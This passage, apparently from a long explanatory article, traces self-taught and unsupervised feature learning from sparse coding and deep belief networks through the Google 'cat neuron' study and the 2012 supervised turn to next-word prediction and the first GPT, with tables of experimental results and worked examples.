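| Handwritten digits | Handwritten English letters | 26 | 28 × 28 pixels |
| Handwritten English letters | Printed letters in various fonts | 26 | 28 × 28 pixels |
| Song snippets from 10 genres | Song snippets from 7 other genres | 7 | Sound frequencies in 50-millisecond windows |
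| 100,000 Reuters news articles | Web pages from the DMOZ directory | 2 | Counts of 500 words |
| 100,000 Reuters news articles | Posts on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups | 2 | Counts of 377 words |

For speed, they first compressed the unlabelled data with PCA and then ran sparse coding on the compressed version.

Raina and colleagues had imagined downloading random pictures without limit, but in the image experiment they learned the dictionary from ten photographs. Ten photographs can still supply many examples, since one that is 512 pixels square contains about 249,000 overlapping patches of 14 × 14 pixels. However, the result depended on edges in a few landscapes, not on the variety of images on the internet.

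Lee reports 46.6% accuracy on Caltech-101 with 15 labelled images per class. Guessing among the 101 classes would get about 1%, and deeper networks later did considerably better on the same images. Across all the tasks, which covered objects, sound and text, Lee reports that test error fell by 11 to 36%. These figures are relative, so a 20% reduction would lower an error rate of 50% to 40%.

Lee attributes part of this success to sparse coding itself, rather than just to learning from unrelated data, because PCA trained on the same unlabelled data did worse. However, any method that turns unlabelled data into features can replace sparse coding in step 1.

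All six sources resemble their targets in some obvious way. Digits and letters are both made of pen strokes, and news articles share a vocabulary with web pages. Each target also had only one source, so the experiments cannot show how quickly the benefit fades as the source becomes less related.

### How much the unlabelled data added

A program could also learn its dictionary from the labelled examples alone. Raina and colleagues compared the two approaches on four of the tasks. The table gives classification accuracy.

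| Task | Labelled examples | Sparse coding on unlabelled data | Sparse coding on labelled data | PCA on labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | 100 | 39.7% | 31.4% | 36.2% |
| | 500 | 58.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% |
| | 5,000 | 73.1% | 73.0% | 73.5% |
| Printed letters | 100 | 7.0% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| | 500 | 16.6% | 14.7% | 11.7% |
| | 1,000 | 23.2% | 22.3% | 19.0% |
| Web pages | 4 | 64.3% | 53.6% | 55.9% |
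| | 10 | 75.9% | 54.8% | 57.0% |
| | 20 | 80.4% | 60.5% | 62.9% |
| Usenet posts | 4 | 63.8% | 50.9% | 60.5% |
| | 10 | 68.7% | 60.8% | 67.9% |

Handwritten letters show the pattern best. With 100 labelled letters, or about four of each, the dictionary learned from digits gives 39.7% accuracy, 3.5 points better than the best alternative. The lead grows to 7.7 points with 500 letters and disappears with 5,000, presumably because 5,000 letters are enough to learn a good dictionary of pen strokes without the digits. The advantage isn't always greatest when labels are scarcest, perhaps because a classifier with very few labels can't make much use of a good representation.

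Accuracy on printed letters improved much less. The lead over the best alternative never reaches two percentage points, and with 100 labels all three methods are close to the 3.8% expected from guessing. Handwriting may be a poor source for printed fonts, which have serifs and thick strokes that pens rarely produce. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because the printed task was also much harder.

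The gains on web pages look much larger, at around 18 points with 10 or 20 labelled pages, but most of that is because the alternatives did so badly. A dictionary learned from four web pages can reconstruct them perfectly by storing a copy of each, which makes it nearly useless for encoding a fifth. On Usenet posts, sparse coding on four labelled examples reached 50.9%, about the same as guessing.

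A harder test is whether the codes work better than plain word counts, which need no dictionary. In 2009 Lee and colleagues, a group that included three of the original paper's authors, wrote that ordinary sparse coding brought only "very small improvements in accuracy" on text. This is consistent with the 2007 table. News articles gave a far better dictionary than four web pages could, but describing a page with that dictionary was hardly better than counting its words.

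### Text classification with a model made for counts

Lee and colleagues blamed the Gaussian noise model and repeated the text experiments on a larger scale with their Poisson version of sparse coding.

The experiments used the dictionary learned from 470,000 Reuters articles, with the penalty set so that about 10% of the weights in each code were non-zero. The target tasks were 60 two-way classification problems. Fifty involved web pages from subcategories of arts, business, health, recreation and sports, and ten involved newsgroup posts. The researchers ran 100 trials with each kind of feature, using 4, 10 or 20 labelled documents. In each case they tried three classifiers and reported the best result. They had picked the three classifiers that worked best on plain word counts, so the choice, if anything, favoured the baseline.

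The table gives average test error, so lower is better. It includes some comparisons that Lee added in the thesis.

| Features | 4 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 29.6% | 24.3% | 18.4% |
| Logarithms of word counts | 29.9% | 23.1% | 16.2% |
| Gaussian codes | 31.2% | 26.1% | 21.4% |
| Gaussian codes and word counts | 26.4% | 22.7% | 17.6% |
| Poisson codes | 25.4% | 18.9% | 15.2% |
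| Poisson codes and word counts | 25.0% | 18.6% | 14.9% |
| Poisson PCA | 32.9% | 26.3% | 24.2% |
| Topic model and word counts | 33.2% | 24.7% | 17.6% |

Gaussian codes did worse than the word counts they replaced at every number of labels. This is negative transfer, meaning the program would have done better without the unlabelled articles. Lee gives standard errors of about 2.8, 2.0 and 1.4 points at 4, 10 and 20 labels, so the deficit is within the noise at 4 and 10 labels and about twice the standard error at 20. Giving the classifier both the word counts and the Gaussian codes lowered the error by 3.2, 1.6 and 0.8 points compared with the counts alone, which fits the earlier remark about "very small improvements".

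Poisson codes beat word counts by 4.2, 5.4 and 3.2 points, cutting the error by between 14 and 22%. The Gaussian codes used the same unlabelled articles and labelled documents, so the articles were useful but the Gaussian model failed to make use of them. Bozinovski's analysis attributed negative transfer to the overlap between the earlier task and the later one, but here the learning method caused it.

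Lee also tried a simpler fix, taking logarithms of the counts to make them look more Gaussian, but it failed. Gaussian codes computed from the logarithms had errors of 30.8%, 28.6% and 22.6%, worse than Gaussian codes computed from ordinary counts at 10 and 20 labels. The logarithms were a good baseline, though, when the classifier used them directly. With 20 labels their error was 16.2%, one point higher than that of the Poisson codes, a difference smaller than the standard error. Compared with this stronger baseline, pre-training clearly helps at 10 labels, but its benefit at 20 is doubtful.

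The right noise model was not enough either. Poisson PCA uses the same distribution as Poisson sparse coding, but it has no sparsity penalty and its patterns must be at right angles to each other. With 20 labels, its error was almost six points higher than that of plain word counts. The topic model in the last row was latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. Although it was designed for text and the researchers chose the best of three sizes, it did worse than word counts alone with 4 labels and about the same with 10 and 20. Lee and colleagues think that sparsity helps because it narrows down which topics can explain the data, whereas a topic model can often explain the same documents with quite different sets of topics.

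A second version of the experiment recorded only whether each word appeared, using the Bernoulli distribution. The codes cut the error from 34.3% to 27.9% with 4 labels, from 23.0% to 20.5% with 10 and from 17.7% to 17.4% with 20, so the gain shrank from 6.4 points to 0.3 as the labels increased. With Poisson codes, the gain was largest at 10 labels.

### Recognising cars in laser scans

Lee and colleagues also tested the method on a robot's view of a parking lot. A laser range finder measures the distance to surrounding surfaces and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. The task was to decide whether a given part of the cloud contained a car. The researchers described the area around a point with a *spin-image*, which records how many other points would hit each cell of a 20 × 10 grid if the grid stood upright on the point and spun around its vertical edge. The Poisson model suits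 spin-images because they consist of counts. The researchers learned the dictionary from 31,000 unlabelled spin-images.

| Features | 4 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw spin-images | 34.2% | 22.4% | 18.4% |
| Poisson codes | 23.7% | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| Poisson codes and raw spin-images | 25.2% | 20.7% | 16.9% |
| Gaussian codes | 36.8% | 31.3% | 28.7% |
| Gaussian codes and raw spin-images | 36.0% | 27.5% | 19.5% |

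With 4 labelled examples, Poisson codes cut the test error by about 30%. With 10 they cut it by about 10%, and with 20 they were slightly worse than the raw spin-images. A code leaves out whatever the dictionary cannot reconstruct. That probably does little harm when the classifier has only 4 examples, but with 20 it can start to use the missing detail. Combining the codes with the raw data restores the detail and gave the lowest error at 20 labels, 16.9%. But Lee found that the logarithms of the raw counts alone reached 17.3%, a difference well within the standard error of 1.4 points.

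Negative transfer is much clearer here than on text. With 20 labels, the error with Gaussian codes was 28.7%, more than ten points higher than with the raw data, a gap of about seven standard errors. Giving the classifier the raw spin-images as well did not fully undo the damage. The classifier could in principle ignore the codes, but it would have to learn to ignore hundreds of extra features from 20 examples or fewer.

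The laser-scan task is also a weaker test of self-taught learning than it appears. Lee and colleagues found patterns in the dictionary that captured the shapes of cars, roads and trees, so the unlabelled scans must have included cars, one of the two classes in the task. This makes the task close to semi-supervised learning, which may explain part of the 30% reduction.

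## Deeper networks and more data, and why the approach lost ground after 2012

The dictionaries of 2007 captured edges and pen strokes, but the classifier still had to learn how these combine into an elephant or a letter. Ng's group and others next tried to learn the combinations from unlabelled data too. They used deep neural networks, which compute several layers of features, each from the layer below. Labels alone did not seem to be enough to train such networks. LeCun (2008), in *Deep Learning*, reported that a network trained only on labels got just 20% of Caltech-101 images right with 30 labelled images per class, while sparse coding had already reached 46.6% with 15. LeCun concluded that tasks with few labels needed unsupervised methods that could learn many layers of features.

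### Training one layer at a time

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to do this, one layer at a time. Each layer is a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, a probability model with two sets of units that are either on (1) or off (0). The visible units v hold the input, and the hidden units h hold its features. A weight Wᵢⱼ connects every visible unit to every hidden unit, and the model gives each combination of v and h the probability

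P(v, h) ∝ exp(Σᵢⱼ vᵢWᵢⱼhⱼ + Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ),

where the constants c and b control how readily each unit turns on by default. For a given input, hidden unit j turns on with probability

σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢWᵢⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The weights of one hidden unit therefore form a pattern, much like a basis vector in sparse coding, and the unit tends to turn on when the input matches that pattern. The same kind of formula produces an input from the hidden units.

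Training makes the unlabelled inputs more probable under the model. The exact slope would require a sum over every possible combination of units, so researchers use an approximation called *contrastive divergence*:

1. Set the visible units to a real input and sample the hidden units.
2. Sample a reconstruction of the input from those hidden units, then sample the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
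3. Change each weight Wᵢⱼ in proportion to how often vᵢ and hⱼ were on together in step 1, minus how often they were on together in step 2.

If a pixel and a hidden unit are on together for 60% of real inputs but only 40% of reconstructions, the weight between them rises. The weights stop changing when the reconstructions have the same statistics as the data.

To build a deep network, Hinton and colleagues trained one machine on the raw inputs, froze its weights, and used its hidden-unit activations as inputs to a second machine, repeating this for each further layer. The result is a *deep belief network*. Researchers can use its top layers to supply frozen features, or fine-tune its weights with labels. The procedure does not require unrelated data, and researchers often pre-trained on the target task's own images with the labels removed.

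### Learning from landscapes again

An ordinary deep belief network does not use the layout of an image, so it has to learn the same edge separately at every position. Full-sized photographs therefore required too much computation. Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, solved this by letting each pattern appear anywhere in the image, much as the group had done for sound.

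They also added a step between layers called *probabilistic max-pooling*. The hidden units for one pattern, each of which detects it at a different position, form blocks of 2 × 2, and at most one unit in a block can be on. A pooling unit turns on whenever any unit in its block is on. If unit k receives the input Iₖ from the layer below, then

P(unit k is on) = exp(Iₖ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(Iₘ)),

P(the pooling unit is off) = 1 / (1 + Σₘ exp(Iₘ)).

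If an edge gives one unit in the block an input of 2 and the other three an input of 0, that unit is on with probability 0.65 and the pooling unit is on with probability 0.91. If the edge moves by one pixel and a neighbouring unit in the block receives the 2 instead, the pooling unit's probability is still 0.91. The next layer therefore gets fewer inputs, and they change less when the object moves a little.

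Lee and colleagues trained two layers on photographs of natural scenes, with 24 patterns in the first layer and 100 in the second. The first layer learned edges, as sparse coding had. Many second-layer patterns responded to contours, corners, angles and the boundaries of surfaces. The researchers then used the activations as frozen features for Caltech-101.

| Features | 15 labelled images per class | 30 labelled images per class |
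|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (2007) | 46.6% | not reported |
| Convolutional network, first layer only | 53.2% | 60.5% |
| Convolutional network, both layers | 57.7% | 65.4% |
| Best single hand-designed feature in the comparison | 59.0% | 66.2% |

This was self-taught learning in the original sense, since landscapes have little to do with the 101 kinds of object. With 15 labels per class, the network beat the 2007 result by 11.1 points. The first layer added 6.6 of those points and the second added 4.5, so most of the gain did not come from depth. The first layer's patterns were edges much like those of 2007, but the program applied them across the whole image, pooled the results and used a better classifier.

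The group had to train the upper layers on photographs of particular objects to get patterns that looked like parts of those objects. Given up to 100 unlabelled images of one Caltech-101 category, such as faces, cars or elephants, the second layer learned parts and the third combined them into whole objects. Someone still had to pick out the photographs of each category, which is a mild form of labelling. Lee, Pham and colleagues (2009) found in *Unsupervised feature learning for audio classification using convolutional deep belief networks* that features learned from unlabelled speech corresponded to phonemes, the basic sounds of a language.

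### Do deep networks gain more from unusual data?

The Stanford results suggested that self-taught learning helps less as the amount of labelled data grows. Bastien, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Self-Taught Learning for Handwritten Character Recognition*, thought this might be a weakness of shallow models. Their task was to recognise handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, with about 650,000 labelled training images. They also built a generator that produced about 82 million extra images by slanting, stretching and thickening characters, some of them taken from printed fonts, scanned text and captchas.

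The deep network had three hidden layers, which the researchers pre-trained as *denoising autoencoders*. Each layer received an input with some values set to zero at random and learned to reconstruct the original. The shallow network had one hidden layer and no pre-training. The table gives each network's error on clean handwriting.

| Training images | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
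| Clean handwriting | 24.2% | 23.7% |
| Distorted characters | 23.0% | 17.1% |
| Distorted characters with added noise and backgrounds | 24.3% | 18.7% |

People paid to do the same task got 18.2% of the characters wrong, largely because characters such as "1" and "l" often can't be told apart out of context. Even though labels were plentiful, training on distorted images cut the deep network's error by more than a quarter, but the shallow network's by only about a twentieth.

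The experiment doesn't show that deep networks gain more from *unlabelled* data, because every distorted image was labelled and fine-tuning used the labels. It also changed depth and pre-training together, so either could explain the difference. Bastien and colleagues acknowledged this and left it to future work.

A second reported gain for the deep network came from training it on all 62 classes and testing it on only some of them, such as the digits. This result is less certain because the appendix lists error rates of 2.6% and 3.56% on digits under headings that would make the network trained on digits alone the better one. The headings are probably swapped, since another table gives 2.7% for a deep network trained on all 62 classes.

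### The push for scale

Most networks of this period were small because training was slow. The deep belief networks that Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) surveyed in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and the researchers wanted to train networks with 100 million. Graphics processors can run thousands of small computations at once if the data stay in the processor's own memory. One pass through a million examples to train a single layer with 45 million parameters took almost 35 hours on a dual-core processor and 29 minutes on a graphics processor. The training time for a four-layer network with about 100 million parameters fell from several weeks to around a day.

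Sparse coding sped up less, by 5 to 15 times, and needed a new algorithm. Feature-sign search adds weights to the code one at a time, which leaves most of a graphics processor idle. Raina and colleagues instead computed the best value of every weight at once, holding the others fixed in each case, and then moved part of the way towards the result. In the earlier example with three patterns and the input (1.2, 1.6), the separate best values, starting from zero, are 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. Together they overshoot badly, because each is computed as if the other two weights were zero. The best step is about halfway, to (0.5, 0.7, 0.9), and further rounds shrink the first two weights towards zero. Each round lowers the objective, so the method ends at the same code as feature-sign search, (0, 0, 1.8).

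Ng then helped to start a much larger project at Google. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion parameters on 10 million frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. They wanted to know whether a network could learn to detect faces when nobody had labelled the images or selected ones that contained faces.

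The network repeated one stage three times. Each stage applied filters to small regions of its input, pooled neighbouring filters and evened out local contrast. For each stage, training minimised

Σᵢ [‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²)].

The term on the left is reconstruction error, as in sparse coding, except that the features W₁ᵀx come from one multiplication instead of a search. The term on the right is a sparsity penalty on groups of features, where Hⱼ defines group j and ε is a tiny constant. Two features with values 3 and 4 add 3 + 4 = 7 to the penalty if they are in separate groups, but √(9 + 16) = 5 if they are in the same group. The penalty is therefore lower when features that are active together, such as those for the same edge in slightly different positions, share a group. The group's total then changes little when the image shifts.

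The researchers tested every unit in the network as a face detector on 37,000 images, about a third of which showed faces. Always answering "no face" would be right 64.8% of the time.

| Detector | Faces | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the untrained network | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| Best unit in the whole network | 81.7% | 74.8% |

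The "cat neuron" became the best-known result of the study, but it was only ten percentage points more accurate than always giving the same answer. The reported accuracies are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best unit and its threshold on the same images they used for scoring, though they treated the baselines the same way. A control experiment gives stronger evidence that the face unit came from the data. When Le and colleagues removed the frames in which a standard program had found a face and trained again, the best unit's accuracy on faces fell to 72.5%, no better than a simple filter. The unlabelled data therefore had to contain the object, though nobody had to mark where it appeared.

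To see whether the features helped with a labelled task, the researchers fine-tuned the network on ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that people had sorted into categories. The network reached 15.8% accuracy on about 22,000 categories, up from the previous best of 9.3%. This is the 70% relative improvement reported in the abstract, but the same network reached 13.6% without pre-training, so about two thirds of the gain came from the network's size and design and only a third from unlabelled data. The pre-training for this test also included ImageNet images, which made it partly semi-supervised.

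The huge cluster was not essential either. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) describes training a network of the same size on three machines with graphics processors. In *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Karpathy and Ng used a far simpler system, based on clustering, to learn features sensitive to faces.

### What did the work?

By 2010 it was clear that pre-training often helped, but not why. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues compared two explanations in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010). The optimisation explanation was that pre-training might start the network at a point from which training can fit the labelled training examples better. The regularisation explanation was that it might steer the network towards solutions that work better on new examples, even if they fit the training examples no better.

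Erhan and colleagues' experiments mostly supported the regularisation explanation. Among networks with the same error on the training data, the pre-trained ones made fewer errors on new data. Pre-training also made small networks worse, as expected if it restricts what a network can learn, since a small network has no capacity to spare. But an ordinary regulariser matters less as labelled data grow, and the advantage of pre-training persisted even with a practically endless stream of labelled digits. Erhan and colleagues proposed that pre-training starts a network in a region of possible solutions that later training rarely leaves. If that were generally true, no amount of labelled data would make pre-training unnecessary.

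Ng's own group found a more awkward explanation for some of its success. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, kept everything in the pipeline fixed except the method that learned the patterns. The simplest method was K-means clustering, which divides the patches into K groups and uses the average of each group, its centroid, as a pattern. The usual code for a patch is a 1 for the nearest centroid and 0 for the rest. The researchers also tried a softer "triangle" code,

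fₖ(x) = max(0, μ − zₖ),

where zₖ is the distance from the patch to centroid k and μ is the average distance to all the centroids. If four centroids lie at distances 1, 2, 4 and 5, the average is 3 and the code is (2, 1, 0, 0), while the usual code is (1, 0, 0, 0).

The main test was CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Features | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 37.3% |
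| K-means, usual code | 68.6% |
| Sparse restricted Boltzmann machine | 72.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% |
| K-means, triangle code, 1,600 patterns | 77.9% |
| Convolutional deep belief network, two layers | 78.9% |
| K-means, triangle code, 4,000 patterns | 79.6% |

One layer of clustering beat every earlier published result, including those of deep networks. A blog post on the paper, *NIPS 2010 (2010)*, had the subtitle "The Deep Learning Killer". Accuracy depended heavily on choices unrelated to learning. Computing a code at every second pixel instead of every pixel lowered accuracy by at least three percentage points, and every fourth pixel lowered it by at least five. Using more patterns helped every method. K-means did much worse unless the researchers first *whitened* the patches, removing the correlations between neighbouring pixels. Sparse coding is much slower to compute, so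 researchers had usually run it with fewer patterns and wider spacing. Some of the differences they attributed to algorithms may have come from these settings.

However, that result came from a dataset with plentiful labels. On STL-10, which has only 100 labelled images per class and a large unlabelled set, the same system reached 51.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for raw pixels. Coates and colleagues concluded that their method was strongest with large labelled training sets, whereas self-taught learning was meant for tasks with few labels.

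Coates and Ng, in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, then asked which matters more, learning the dictionary or encoding new inputs with it. They paired several ways of learning a dictionary with several ways of encoding. The choice of encoder mattered more. A dictionary from fast clustering worked about as well as one from sparse coding, and so did a dictionary of patches picked at random from the training images. For encoding, a simple rule was often enough:

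fⱼ(x) = max(0, bⱼ · x − α).

Sparse coding kept an advantage as an encoder when labelled examples were few.

*Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding (2012)* explains why such a crude rule works by showing that it is exactly one step of a standard optimisation method, starting from zero, on the sparse coding objective with non-negative weights. With the three-pattern dictionary and α = γ/2 = 0.2, the rule gives (1.0, 1.4, 1.8), the same values the parallel algorithm's first round aimed for before it shortened the step. The full search would go on to set the first two weights to zero as the patterns compete, but this competition evidently adds little for a classifier with many labels.

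The findings weaken the case for elaborate dictionary learning more than the case for self-taught learning. Patches of photographs often contain edges, so a random sample of them supplies much of what a learned dictionary would. This approach still uses unlabelled data, though it involves little learning.

The 2011 Unsupervised and Transfer Learning Challenge tested how useful learned representations were when few labels were available. Teams received large unlabelled datasets from several fields, including handwriting, images, video and text, and submitted only representations. The organisers then trained simple linear classifiers on those representations with 1 to 64 labelled examples per class. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal won the final phase by stacking several unsupervised layers, with a different combination for each dataset. Learning many layers without labels could therefore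 still win when labels were extremely scarce, but it took a lot of tuning for each dataset.

### The turn to labelled data

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the annual ImageNet competition with a convolutional network of 60 million parameters, trained entirely on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from its five guesses for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers wrote that they had left out unsupervised pre-training for simplicity, though they expected it to help.

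The same team also trained a version of the network on an older release of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, where it reached 32.6% accuracy. Le and colleagues at Google had reached 19.2% on that release with pre-training and 16.1% without. The new network was about a sixteenth the size of theirs and trained in under a week on two graphics processors. Hinton's students achieved this without pre-training, although his own method had been the main reason to pre-train deep networks.

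In *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, an interview with Beyer (2015), Sutskever recalled that training one layer at a time had been extremely popular when this work began. Sutskever had come to think that a large, deep network with enough labelled data would almost certainly succeed, and Krizhevsky had written unusually fast code for graphics processors. New techniques also provided some of the benefits of pre-training. The 2012 network used units that are easier to train in deep stacks, and it switched off random units during training (*dropout*), a powerful form of regularisation. Erhan and colleagues had found that pre-training still helped with large amounts of labelled data, but their networks were small and used neither technique.

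For tasks with few labelled images, researchers began to reuse the features of networks trained on labelled ImageNet. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus kept the layers of one such network frozen and trained a new classifier on top for Caltech-101. It reached 83.8% accuracy with 15 labelled images per class and 86.5% with 30, while the same network trained from scratch reached 22.8% and 46.5%. Lee and colleagues' convolutional deep belief network, which was pre-trained without labels, had reached 57.7% and 65.4%. Unsupervised pre-training therefore still helped when labels were scarce, but features learned from labelled ImageNet worked better.

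Reusing a network trained on ImageNet was ordinary transfer learning. Ng's group had objected that somebody has to label the source data, but this objection lost much of its force because ImageNet had to be labelled only once, and anyone with a new task could then download a trained network. ImageNet also helped because it contains many of the same kinds of object as Caltech-101, which landscape images do not.

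For the next few years researchers measured unsupervised features against this standard. *Object-Centric Representation Learning from Unlabeled Videos* (2016), for example, describes a network trained on a million unlabelled pairs of image regions. When the researchers used its features to retrieve images of the same kind of object, 32% of the results were correct, compared with 17% for an untrained network. They also compared both with the same architecture trained on labelled ImageNet. The comparison between unsupervised and supervised features was uneven in that, as *Unsupervised Learning by Predicting Noise* points out, nobody had tried the clustering-based methods at a scale comparable to supervised training.

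Sutskever told Beyer that unsupervised learning did not yet have an important application in which it made "a profound difference". He thought success would be a system that passively watched a lot of YouTube videos and could then recognise objects more accurately than would otherwise be possible. Google's experiment had tried almost exactly that and gained two or three percentage points. Sutskever was still convinced that progress on unsupervised learning would lead to an explosion of new applications.

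In a 2020 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Andrew Ng*, Ng said the early emphasis on unsupervised learning was what the group "really got wrong", at least for the time. The emphasis came partly from an argument that Hinton had sketched on a napkin around 2005. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds. If each connection stores one bit, a person must learn about 10⁵ bits every second. No parent supplies labels at that rate, so most of what people know must come from unlabelled experience. Ng called the argument crude and problematic. Even if it is right about people, it doesn't show that the algorithms of 2005 could extract that information.

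Ng thought the group had been right about scale. A graph by Adam Coates, in which larger models always performed better, persuaded Ng to propose the project at Google, although senior colleagues warned that it was a bad career move.

Later in the interview, Ng said that an academic with an unlimited budget and no need for quick results should probably work on unsupervised learning. He said researchers had dropped sparse coding and similar ideas when they "got distracted by how well supervised learning was doing". At the time of the interview, he was most excited by self-supervised learning, in which researchers make up a prediction task whose answers come from the data, such as guessing a word deleted from a sentence. Ando and Zhang's artificial tasks of 2005 were an early example.

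## Learning from text by predicting the next or a missing word

Sparse coding, Boltzmann machines and autoencoders all learn by turning an input into a description and rebuilding the input from it. A system can rebuild an input perfectly by copying it, without learning anything, so each method needs a way to prevent or discourage copying. Sparse coding penalises the weights, for instance, and the denoising autoencoders of Bastien and colleagues damage the input first. Prediction goes further by withholding part of the input, which the system has to work out from the rest.

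Text suits this approach because any word in any document can be withheld for the model to predict. In 2005, Ando and Zhang designed prediction tasks for text by hand, but predicting the next word requires no such design and works on any document.

### Next-word loss and perplexity

A language model reads the beginning of a text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Modern models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed list of tens of thousands. For a text of n tokens w₁, …, wₙ, the training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

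L = −(1/n) Σₜ ln P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

Suppose the text begins "The elephant" and continues "raised its trunk." The full stop counts as a token.

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| raised | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| its | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| trunk | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| . | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The four numbers add up to 4.605, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.151. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 3.16. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among slightly more than three equally likely tokens. If it had given "trunk" a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the loss would be 1.325 and the perplexity 3.76. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply, since a correct token that was given a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum.

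DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026) traces perplexity to a 1977 paper by Frederick Jelinek and three colleagues at IBM, who wanted to measure how hard a speech recognition task was. Vocabulary size was misleading, because a task with a thousand words is much easier if some words nearly always follow certain others.

The loss also measures compression. An ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store a token to which the model gave probability p, so the four tokens above take about 6.6 bits. This connects prediction with earlier methods such as sparse coding, whose objective was also a negative log-probability. *Language Modeling Is Compression* reports that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their raw size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, standard formats designed for images and sound, compressed them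 to 58.5% and 30.3%. These figures leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the files, so the method is impractical for compressing them. But the results show that something learned from text carries over to other types of data.

### Why one word can require grammar, facts and inference

Consider this sentence with its last word missing:

"Maria grew up in Madrid but was born in Lisbon, so her twin brother was born in the capital of ___."

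A model that has learned only grammar can predict that a place name should follow. If it spreads its probability evenly over 200 countries, its loss is ln 200, or about 5.3. A model that has also learned the capitals can narrow the choice to Spain and Portugal, and if it gives them equal probability, the loss falls to 0.69. To do better, it has to use the fact that twins are normally born in the same place, and that the answer depends on Maria's birthplace rather than the city where she grew up. If it assigns 95% probability to "Portugal", the loss is 0.05.

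Predicting a word can require knowledge of geography or logic, even though nobody has labelled the text as an exercise in either. Learning either one lowers the same prediction loss, so training on enough text encourages a model to learn both. Most words need much less knowledge to predict. "Of" is easy to guess after "the capital", and a model can lower its average loss a good deal through grammar and common phrases alone. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to make any particular inference.

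### Dai and Le: pre-training a recurrent network

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Andrew Dai and Quoc Le compared reconstruction with prediction. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a fixed-size list of numbers as its memory. One version learned to predict the next word. The other, a *sequence autoencoder*, read a whole passage and then had to reproduce it from its memory, which was too small to hold an exact copy of a long text. They then used each version's weights as the starting point for an ordinary classifier and fine-tuned it.

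The main test was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. The dataset had 25,000 labelled reviews for training and another 50,000 without labels.

| Starting point | Test error |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 13.50% |
| Pre-trained word vectors only | 10.00% |
| Next-word prediction | 7.64% |
| Sequence autoencoder | 7.24% |

Pre-training cut the error by almost half compared with random weights, and by about a quarter compared with a network that already had pre-trained vectors for single words. Reconstruction did slightly better than prediction. The experiment was closer to semi-supervised learning than to self-taught learning, since the unlabelled texts were film reviews, like the labelled ones.

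### GPT: one model, many tasks

Three years later, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI pre-trained a single model on unrelated text, more than 7,000 unpublished books, and used it for a dozen tasks. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018) describes this model, the first GPT, which had 12 layers and about 117 million parameters.

GPT replaced the recurrent network with a *transformer*, which doesn't have to squeeze everything it has read into one fixed-size memory. At each layer, the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v for every token, each of them a list of numbers. The token at position t then gives every position s up to its own the weight

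aₜₛ = exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ · kᵣ / √d),

where d is the length of the queries and keys and the sum runs over the positions up to t. The output for position t is the average of the values with these weights. When the model has read "The elephant raised its", the position of "its" can put most of its weight on "elephant", and it could do the same if "elephant" were 300 tokens back. The restriction to earlier positions stops the model from looking at the word it has to predict.

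For each target task, the researchers added one linear layer on top and fine-tuned the whole network, usually for only three passes through the labelled data. They turned every task into a single text. To decide whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two with a separating token. For a multiple-choice question, they joined the question to each answer in turn and compared the scores.

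GPT beat the best earlier results on 9 of the 12 tasks. Radford and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and averaged the scores across tasks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 74.7 |
| LSTM instead of a transformer | 69.1 |
| No pre-training | 59.9 |

Pre-training added 14.8 points, much more than the choice of network did. But on RTE, a sentence-inference test with about 2,500 labelled pairs, GPT still scored only 56.0%, compared with 61.7% for an older system trained on several tasks at once.

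### BERT: predicting words in the middle

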